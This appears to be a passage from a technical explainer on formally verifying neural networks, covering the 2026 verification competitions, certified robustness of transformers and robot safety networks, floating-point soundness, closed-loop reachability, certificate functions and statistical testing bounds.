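The inequalities force h₂ to equal s when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. If a could take fractional values, they would allow h₂ to be as large as (s + 1)/2, which is the line from the linear relaxation. An exact solver therefore starts from much the same approximation as a bound-propagation tool and then branches on a. Because the problem is NP-complete, every known exact method needs exponentially many branches in the worst case.

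How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is written as well as on what it computes. ReluSplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided ReLUs. On a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, solved 43 per cent of them.

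Engineers can make a network easier to verify by penalising loose computed bounds during training. In principle this could help a lot. According to the textbook, researchers have shown that even interval bounds can be precise for a suitably constructed network, but the construction probably grows exponentially with the size of the input domain.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Proofs of this kind began with the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced a solver called Reluplex and tested it on ten properties of these networks. Each network has five inputs that describe the encounter, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest output. Ladner and colleagues report that the original runs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition,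 three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

Of the 186 claims, 139 are true and 47 are false. A false claim does not necessarily mean the network is faulty, because later work applied the first four properties to all 45 networks, including some that the original study had not checked against them.

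The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 instances, which the organisers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the instances. Almost a third of the instances came from one benchmark with very small networks, and without it α,β-CROWN solved 91 per cent. The table shows its results on eight benchmarks.

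| Benchmark | Property | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | The advisory obeys a rule throughout a region of flight states | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | A sentence filter gives the positive label throughout a box of encoded sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU | A logic formula, written as a network, has no solution | up to 35,000 | 100 s | 50 | 50 | 0 |
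| VGG-16 | The label survives small changes to one, some or all pixels | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | The label survives small changes to all pixels | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | The same | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | The same | up to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

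The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the instances unsolved for vision transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Some VGG-16 instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. The SAT ReLU networks encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as the networks in the NP-hardness proof do, and four tools solved every instance.

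The shares of benchmark instances solved don't show how verifiers perform on ordinary images, because the people who propose benchmarks choose instances of suitable difficulty. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that a basic version of CROWN could handle. The same competition report includes a better measure from Konstantin Kaulen, who trained six networks to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One of them, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), labelled 83.5 per cent of the images correctly. For 66.0 per cent, the verifier proved that the label was correct and stayed so when every pixel changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. Only 6.6 per cent of the runs hit the time limit, so at least 10.9 per cent of the images were labelled correctly but had a real counterexample within that range. A network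 trained for changes of up to 8 levels labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier proved the same for 35.5 per cent under those changes. Faster verifiers would resolve the timeouts, but the other failures are due to the networks themselves.

The traffic-sign results are worse. The networks classified between 82 and 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, but the tools proved none of the 45 robustness claims, which allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels. For 36 of the claims, α,β-CROWN found a changed image that the network misclassified.

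### How many of the proofs are proofs

Most of the wrong results in the 2026 competition have ordinary explanations. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955 wrong results, but many of these were true violations reported with counterexamples that a last-minute bug had corrupted. NeuralSAT had 94, 86 of them on the sentence-filter benchmark. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with planted counterexamples.

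Tools can also score points for answers that are not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, looks for the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if none of them breaks it. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers credited it with 204 such verdicts, because a verdict of "holds" earns points unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. NNV and its successor n2v can fall back on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties held, 77 more than any other tool could prove. This result needs independent confirmation, because the benchmark's designers had already removed most images with counterexamples, which left little chance of exposing a false proof, and because ACT had ten penalised results elsewhere.

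Bak and Wehbe produced Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This makes the question of trust more pressing, although Vibecheck had no penalised results in the main track. Users of any verifier would be better off with a proof that a short, separate program can check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Transformers, language models and robot policies

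Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because of attention, the step that sets how much weight each part of the input receives. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Interval bounds ignore the fact that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The ranges alone would allow the second weight to equal the first. But the lowest values already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is always the largest.

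The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, label about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly and use a simpler form of normalisation than standard transformers. The 123 proofs show that the label stays the same when the brightness of every pixel changes by one level.

Zhang and colleagues studied a larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. They tried to prove that the most likely token stays the same when each number in the encoded prompt changes by up to 0.002. They proved this for 45 of 50 samples when comparing that token with only the 20 likeliest tokens, and for 20 of 50 when comparing it with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000.

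These results cover only a small region around each prompt, which contains no other prompt. By the researchers' calibration, a change of 0.002 is at most 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest replacement of one token by another. The results are also not strict proofs. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation and must then bound the error, but Zhang and colleagues estimated that error from samples and doubled it for safety. They searched 450 cases for counterexamples and found none, which is good evidence for the results. Their results for attention in the first layer, however, are fully analytical. Computing time rises steeply with size. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and inputs of eight tokens, one sample took about 45 minutes, even though the property tested concerned only the attention in the second layer.

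In the safeNLP benchmark, a large model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network labels the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists. A proof covers the small network on that box, but not a rewording whose list falls outside it. A refutation may involve a list that no sentence produces. The verifiers refuted 61 per cent of the claims, even though the designers had trained the networks to be robust in these boxes.

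*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids the size problem by dividing the controller in two. In one of its simulations, a vision-language-action model (a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands) passes 16 numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a safety network with two layers of 32 units. The safety network also receives 11 distance readings from a laser scanner, and it chooses whether to turn left, turn right or go forward. The property checked is that, for certain distance readings, the most probable action is never a forbidden one, whatever the 16 numbers are, so the result holds even if the large model misidentifies everything in view.

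Corsi and colleagues certified 91.2 per cent of the safety network's input space in this way, and a runtime shield handles the rest. Their verifier relies partly on sampling, so the guarantee is probabilistic. With 99.99 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume violates the property. This bound does not limit how often the robot encounters the violating inputs, which might be frequent if it spends its day between walls and furniture.

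The method works for rules that can be stated in terms of distance readings, such as not driving forward when something is close. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't express rules that depend on recognising what an object is. For the delivery vehicle, a laser scanner could support the rule "never drive into an object", but "never enter an occupied crossing" also requires telling a pedestrian from a bollard.

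### A box around one photograph

Local robustness covers only small changes to particular images, so it guarantees little about new images from the street. Enlarging the box of allowed changes around each image would cover more harmless changes, but it would soon also include changes that should alter the network's output.

Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian covered from head to foot by a coat 10 brightness levels darker than the tarmac. The white stripes of the crossing are 150 levels brighter than the tarmac. If the vehicle had stood slightly further to the left, the stripes would have shifted by one pixel, changing the values along their edges by up to 150 levels. A box large enough to include this shifted image also includes the original with the pedestrian painted over in tarmac grey, which changes values by only 10 levels. The network should give a high belief for the original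 and a low belief for the painted-over image, so no good network could satisfy the property on the whole box. A box of 9 levels excludes the painted-over image, but it also excludes the shifted one.

A better region would follow how real images vary. MetaRoom, another competition benchmark, tries this for camera movements. It uses a three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier checks the box between these values. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances. However, the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a vehicle at 30 km/h covers in about a millionth of a second. Larger movements would run into the problem with the stripes.

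Other benchmarks attach an image generator to the network under test, so the verifier works with the generator's few inputs instead of thousands of pixels. In one, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The network under test estimates the distance from the image, and the property is that this estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 8 of 21 instances and refuted it for 12. Such a proof covers a family of scenes, including shifts that no useful pixel box could contain.

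But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include grey coats, and a refutation may result from a flaw in the generator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* points out that the numbers describing the surroundings have no physical meaning, so engineers have to choose wide ranges for them, which makes the set of images very large and the bounds loose.

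So far nobody has a formula for "every image of an occupied crossing". An operator could verify the boxes around a million photographs, and the next image from the street would almost certainly lie outside all of them. If the verifier were fast enough, the vehicle could instead verify a box around each new image as it arrives, but that would show only that small changes to the image don't affect the network's output. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in the image may fail to detect them throughout the box. Randomised smoothing, which estimates robustness from many noisy copies of an image, scales better but also covers only small changes to a given image.

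### Specifications on output probabilities

A rule about the belief b(t) is no harder to verify than a rule about any other output. Networks that give the probability of a single event usually compute a score r first and then set b = 1/(1 + e^(−r)). The belief is at least 0.9 exactly when r is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so the verifier can skip the last step and check this linear condition on r.

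With several classes, the usual formula (softmax) makes each probability depend on all the scores. Even so, one of m classes has a probability of at least 0.9 if its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(9(m − 1)), which is about 4.4 for ten classes. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a verifier that relies on it may fail to prove some true claims.

The competition benchmark closest to pedestrian detection uses a reduced version of YOLO, an object detector. The network divides an image into 169 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, each with a confidence score. The property to be proved is that after any small change to the image, at least one box, not necessarily the same one each time, still identifies the object with confidence above a fixed threshold. α,β-CROWN proved this property for 66 of the 72 instances and refuted it for none.

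Since 2026, the competition's specification language has also been able to express comparisons between two runs of the same network, such as a requirement that the belief never falls when the pedestrian comes closer. A new benchmark of such monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu had 50 instances, and the leading tools refuted all of them.

The property of Corsi and colleagues concerns only the most probable action, which is sufficient if the robot always takes that action. If the robot instead picks actions at random according to their probabilities, a forbidden action with a probability of 0.3 will soon occur. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so guaranteeing that such a robot never takes a forbidden action requires removing those actions before the draw.

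None of these proofs shows that the probabilities are accurate. A verifier can prove that b(t) is at least 0.9 for every image in a set, but this doesn't show that someone is there at least nine times out of ten. That depends on how often the vehicle encounters each image on the streets, which can't be determined from the network's weights.

### Real numbers and real chips

The proofs so far concern networks that calculate with exact real numbers. Chips normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Double precision has 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even numbers, and the usual rule rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³.

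Szász and colleagues show that a verifier's interval can miss a chip's actual output even when the verifier takes the usual precaution against rounding error, which is to round the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. If the verifier adds in the first order, it replaces 2⁵³ + 1 with the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2 and finishes with [0, 2], which contains both possible answers. In the second order it never needs to round and finishes with [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a chip using the first order would produce.

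Their theorem generalizes this to hardware that uses the standard floating-point format and any fixed rounding rule, and that may add numbers in any order. There are always some inputs and some order of addition that produce a value outside the verifier's interval. They prove the same for zonotope methods. The result also applies to methods such as CROWN, which reduce to interval arithmetic for simple sums.

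Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the order of addition can change with the software library or the number of inputs processed together, and sometimes from one run to the next. If the order is fixed and known, a verifier that follows it exactly is sound for the deployed network. Otherwise, the verifier would have to find the worst order. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find it, and they suspect that the search is NP-hard.

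The misleading networks, built to behave differently on different hardware, show that someone could exploit the gap on purpose. A buyer of a finished network should worry about this more than a company that trains its own, because ordinary networks rarely contain enormous numbers that cancel out. In ordinary networks, rounding matters mainly when an output is very close to its limit. The competition's organisers also had to deal with rounding. Until 2025 they accepted counterexamples that broke a specification only within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. They now test counterexamples against the exact specification, on one fixed version of the software.

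A verifier also doesn't need to find the worst order of addition if looser bounds are acceptable. A standard result in numerical analysis is that, in any order, the computed sum of n numbers differs from the exact sum by at most (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ for double precision and 2⁻²⁴ for single precision, with rounding to the nearest number. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the error in single precision is at most about 0.006. Widening every interval by this bound would make it safe for all orders of addition, although the verifier would also have to allow for rounding in the multiplications. In the example with 2⁵³, the margin is about 4, so the interval would include 0. A network with huge cancelling weights would get bounds too wide to prove anything, which is appropriate because such weights are suspicious.

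With fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions no longer affects the result. The chip stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step, such as 1/256, and adds them as integers. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, provided that the sums don't exceed the available range. Rounding still occurs when the chip multiplies numbers or when the weights are converted to fixed point, but the error has a known limit, so Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification. Many small devices already use it because it saves power. Converting the weights changes the network slightly, so engineers must either verify the converted version or add the rounding limit to the bounds for the original.

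## Proofs about the controller and its surroundings together

To prove that a vehicle stays in its lane or stops before a crossing, a verifier needs a model of the vehicle's motion as well as the network. Most proofs of this kind leave out the camera. They assume that the controller π receives the state itself, or a measurement whose error e(t) never exceeds a stated bound:

u(t) = π(x(t) + e(t)),  x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

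For a camera, someone has to establish that bound separately.

### Following a set of states through time

A simulation follows one starting state. Reachability analysis follows all of them at once:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that shape, using the same bound propagation as for a network alone.
3. Push the shape and the range of outputs through the physics, which gives a new shape that contains every possible next state.
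4. Check whether the new shape overlaps the unsafe set. If it doesn't, return to step 2.

If none of the shapes overlaps the unsafe set, no path from the starting states reaches it within the steps covered. An overlap may only mean that the shape is too large, so the verifier can look for a real unsafe path, split the starting set into smaller pieces, or return "unknown".

The vehicle also keeps moving between control updates. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) holds each command constant until the next update and encloses the whole motion in between, so a brief collision can't go unnoticed. The definition in *Closing the Loop* (2026) allows the unsafe set to change at every step, so the set could cover the positions a pedestrian might have reached by then.

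Suppose x is the delivery vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, positive to the right. At each step, the controller steers back by half the measured distance. A network with two ReLUs can compute this correction exactly, because −0.5x = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x). With perfect measurements, the next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so a vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.5 metres after one step and 0.25 metres after two.

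If the measurement has an error e of up to 0.1 metres, the next state is 0.5x − 0.5e. The largest possible distance r becomes 0.5r + 0.05 at each step, giving the sequence 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, which approaches 0.1. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) covers both measurement errors like this and disturbances to the motion.

### Why the computed set grows

The calculation worked because it kept the connection between x and the steering command. Suppose a verifier keeps only their ranges. With perfect measurements, x lies in [−1, 1] and the command in [−0.5, 0.5], so the verifier can conclude only that their sum lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. This range includes the impossible case of a vehicle that is 1 metre too far right and steers further right. Each step makes the range 1.5 times as wide, so after ten steps the verifier's bound on the distance is 58 metres, while the true maximum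 is about a millimetre.

One remedy is to treat several steps as a single calculation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability and the step-by-step version concrete. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the same choice as running a one-step calculation T times or running one calculation through T copies of the loop. The single calculation preserves more of the connections between steps but takes more computation, because T copies of the loop form a much deeper network.

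The shape used to enclose the possible states matters as well. If a system turns a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step, an upright box around the turned square has to be √2 times as wide, and the next step turns the whole box. After eight steps the square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. Shapes that can turn with the set avoid this growth. Nonlinear dynamics and ReLUs whose inputs could be either positive or negative add a little more error at every step, and later steps carry it forward.

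Splitting the starting set reduces all of these errors. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) used bounds that were looser than those of earlier methods but much faster to compute. Using some of the saved time to split the starting set gave tighter bounds overall than the earlier methods. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each variable produces 16 pieces for four variables and 4,096 for twelve.

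### The 2026 competition for closed loops

The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) runs a yearly competition with a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools (CORA, immrax, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach) attempted 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. The organisers don't rank the tools.

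| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon (control steps) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | All four tools proved it |
| Cart steadied by a swinging weight | 4 | 20 s (20) or 5 s (10) | At least three tools proved it for each of three controllers |
| Simple car model | 4 | 10 s (50) | Three tools proved it |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | Three tools proved it; immrax refuted it under a different model |
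| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s or 0.4 s (20) | Two tools proved it for one controller; three refuted it for the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | Three tools refuted it |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | Two tools proved it |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 4 | 6 s (30) | Two tools proved it for both controllers |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s (10) | Proofs and refutations for particular cases |
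| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | Unsolved |

A benchmark with few state variables can remain open while one with more is proved. CORA proved the property for the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only from starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The cart-pole has four variables, but its controller acts 500 times in ten seconds, and every action adds some error. CORA proved the cart-pole property after shrinking each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

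In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's computed set of reachable states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved shape of the limit. The starting set also leaves little room for error, since its fastest and closest state has a speed of 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

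Training can make a closed loop much easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has an ordinary controller and one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds on the set-trained one.

Other results depend on details of the model. Three tools proved the single-pendulum property for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous updates, and under that assumption the same network breaks the specification. (For attitude control, the competition report lists immrax's result as a refutation in a table and as a proof in the text.)

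For vertical collision avoidance, the original claim covers four rates of descent and every acceleration the pilot may choose. The tools checked only two pilot strategies, always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer together. They found near-collisions at three of the four rates, so the claim as a whole is false. At the slowest rate, they proved safety for both strategies, but not for a pilot who switches between them.

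The cruise-control proof is the closest to road driving. The car ahead starts at about 32 metres per second and brakes at about 2 metres per second squared, and the tools proved that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds. The car ahead is then still travelling at about 23 metres per second and slowing down. The proof doesn't cover later times or harder braking.

All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and none processes images. Progress has also slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) evaluated five tools on the same 12 benchmarks, and the four that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same instances as before. The main improvement was that JuliaReach ran faster.

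### Proofs without a time limit

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) reports that reachability tools rarely handle more than a few hundred steps. At ten steps per second, that is less than about a minute of driving. But sometimes checking a single step is enough to cover all later ones. In the lane example with measurement error, every state in [−1, 1] leads to a state in [−0.55, 0.55], which is inside [−1, 1]. The same calculation therefore applies to every later step, so a vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centre stays within 1 metre for ever. A set that the system can't leave once inside is called invariant.

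Certificate functions extend this idea to systems where a suitable set is harder to guess. They assign a number to each state, and a condition on how that number changes in one step implies a property of all future steps.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability if it is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the target is reached. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that a verifier can check over a box of states. For every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the next state is still in the box and V has fallen by at least a fixed fraction κ. If this holds, any path that starts in the box with V below ρ stays in that region and converges to the target.

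In the lane example, V(x) = |x| works with κ = 0.5 when measurements are perfect. If errors can add up to ν to V at each step, V stays at or below ρ as long as ρ ≥ ν/κ. Here ν = 0.05, so the smallest such ρ is 0.1 metres, as before.

For continuous motion, verifiers usually leave out a tiny region around the target, where V is almost flat and the strict inequality is hard to prove. They then prove that the system enters this region and stays there, which is good enough for most vehicles.

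A barrier function proves safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. Take the delivery vehicle at distance d from an occupied crossing and speed v. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs v²/8 metres to stop, so its margin is

m = d − v²/8

The vehicle can still stop in time as long as m is not negative. If the controller commands an acceleration a, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/4), which is zero under full braking (a = −4). The barrier condition limits how fast the margin may shrink:

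v(1 + a/4) ≤ αm

where α is a positive constant. The margin then shrinks at most exponentially and never becomes negative. With α = 1 per second, the vehicle may coast at 30 km/h until it is 17 metres from the crossing, and after that it must brake. (Engineers can also enforce this condition during driving, by correcting any command that breaks it.)

The proof doesn't cover a crossing that comes into view too late, as with the parked van, because the margin is then negative from the start. The calculation also assumes that the brakes respond instantly and that the controller updates continuously, so a controller that updates ten times a second needs some extra margin.

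The remaining step is to show that the network satisfies the condition for every d and v with m ≥ 0, which involves only the network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) divides the work in this way for highway driving. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for physical systems, first proves that the car stays safe forever if it takes only actions from a permitted set. A network verifier then has to show that the network always picks a permitted action. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes an earlier use of the same method on aircraft collision avoidance.

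The division works only if someone can prove the part about the physics. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), the drone's motion was too complicated for the tools that can handle unlimited time. The researchers therefore settled for two simpler problems, one with the full motion over a limited time and one covering the network but not the motion.

### Average decrease in random systems

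Gusts of wind and slippery patches are easier to describe by probabilities than by fixed bounds. A certificate for a random system needs to satisfy its condition only on average. Let B be a function of the state with three properties:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected next value of B is no higher than its current value.

Mathematicians call a quantity with the third property a supermartingale. Together, the three properties imply that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from the starting state x₀ is at most B(x₀).

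To see why, imagine many runs of the system, and freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe. The average of B over all runs can't rise at any step, so after n steps it is still at most B(x₀). Each frozen run contributes at least 1 to the average, and the others contribute at least 0. The average is therefore at least the share of frozen runs:

P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ E[B after n steps] ≤ B(x₀)

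This holds for every n, so it also bounds the chance of ever becoming unsafe.

Take a walk that moves up by 1 with probability 0.1 and down by 1 with probability 0.9. It starts at 0, and 6 is dangerous. Let B(x) = 9^(x−6), which is 1 at the danger point. A step up multiplies B by 9 and a step down divides it by 9, so the expected next value is

(0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9) B(x) = (0.9 + 0.1) B(x) = B(x)

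The chance of ever reaching 6 is therefore at most B(0) = 9⁻⁶, or about 1.9 in a million. The bound is exact for this walk because the walk can't jump over 6, and runs that never reach 6 drift down to where B approaches zero.

Suppose the true probability of moving up is 0.2. The original proof still contains no error, but its model is wrong. The expected next value of 9^(x−6) is now almost 1.9 times its current value, so the third property fails. The correct base is 4, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8/4 = 1, and the chance of reaching 6 is 4⁻⁶, or about 2.4 in ten thousand, which is 130 times the certified figure. If each of 10,000 vehicles started such a walk every morning, the operator would expect one failure about every 53 days but would get more than two a day.

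An engineer who knows only that the upward probability is at most 0.2 can use B(x) = 4^(x−6) from the start. Its expected value never rises for any probability up to 0.2, even one that changes from step to step, but it gives the weaker bound of 2.4 in ten thousand. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, let the certificate depend on the unknown probability as well as the state. They treat the unknown as an extra state variable that never changes, so they can reuse existing proof methods. For the walk, this gives the certificate ((1 − q)/q)^(x−6) for every upward probability q below 0.5. Someone still has to justify the range of q, and if q can reach 0.5, the walk may be certain to reach 6.

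Certificates are worth checking by hand, and doing so is easy. In an example by Mallik and Žikelić, a position s changes at each step by a + u plus noise that averages −0.25. An opponent chooses a between 0 and 0.6, and u is an unknown constant between −0.25 and −0.125. They give the certificate 0.011s − u − 0.00002 as proof that s stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1, whatever the opponent does. But if the opponent always chooses 0.6 and u is −0.125, s rises by 0.225 per step on average. The certificate then rises too, which violates the condition it must satisfy. This is an error in the printed example and does not affect the theorem behind it.

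For a random system, often no certificate can give a useful bound on the chance of failure over unlimited time. If normally distributed gusts push the delivery vehicle sideways at every step, for example, a large enough gust will eventually push it out of its lane. A weaker condition lets the expected value of B rise by up to c per step. By the same argument, the chance of failure within T steps is then at most B(x₀) + cT.

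To guarantee safety with probability 1, the proof would need B(x₀) = 0. Since B can't be negative or rise on average, it would then stay at zero with probability 1. The set where B is zero would in effect be an ordinary invariant set, so Mallik and Žikelić recommend ordinary barrier functions for this case.

### Certificates proposed by a network

The base 9 in the random walk came from solving a short equation. For a nonlinear vehicle with a network controller, there is usually no equation to solve by hand, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. A sound checker then tests the certificate, so nobody has to trust the training. If the network proposed 10^(x−6) for the walk, the checker would compute 0.1 × 10 + 0.9/10 = 1.09 and reject it. If the next proposal were 8^(x−6), the factor would be about 0.91, and the checker would accept it with a bound of 3.8 in a million,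 which is valid but about twice the true figure.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general method. A network learns from samples of the system's motion, and a solver that uses the full model then checks the conditions at every state. Any state where the solver finds that a condition fails is added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. The method can also train the controller together with its certificate.

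Li, Zhong and colleagues report that learning from counterexamples often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They instead train on the verifier's bounds, to directly reduce the worst violation that the verifier can't rule out. For a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, this produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, apply a similar idea to random systems in continuous time. They divide the state space into cells and compute the worst possible violation in each. When the total reaches zero, training is finished and the certificate is proved. On a family of test systems with a guaranteed success probability of 0.95, the time needed rose steeply with the number of state variables:

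| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

They also trained a controller and a certificate together for a three-variable model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors. The task was to move from near-hover to forward flight despite random disturbances. After about 23 hours, they had a proof that the controller succeeds with probability at least 0.95. The controller succeeded in every simulated flight, so the true probability may be higher than 0.95.

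For a system with ten variables, Kong and colleagues checked the conditions at a million random states instead of everywhere, which took 94 seconds. With 99.9999999 per cent confidence, the conditions hold except on a region that contains at most 0.013 per cent of the states, weighted by how often the sampling picks them. The certificate guarantees a success probability of at least 0.999994 only if the conditions hold in that region too. Otherwise it proves nothing about the success probability, because even a very small region could be a thin layer that every path has to cross.

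## Statistical bounds from sampled tests

Statistical testing needs no model of the camera or the street, because engineers run the whole vehicle and count its failures. The guarantee holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same conditions as later use. A trial might be one approach to a crossing that engineers pick at random from all the approaches on the delivery routes.

### What a clean record proves

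If the vehicle fails each trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n. After 3,000 approaches without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000. The bound rises to 6.9/n at 99.9 per cent confidence, or to 4.7/n at 95 per cent confidence if one test fails.

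The 95 per cent means that a vehicle with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the vehicle is safe.

To support a rate of one entry into an occupied crossing per million hours, the operator needs three million hours of driving without one. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day can accumulate those hours in 30 days, but this puts 10,000 unproven vehicles on the street. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that rate takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years for one vehicle running day and night.

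### Why testing falls short of one in a billion

In their classic 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one computer on test, and 114 years with 10,000.

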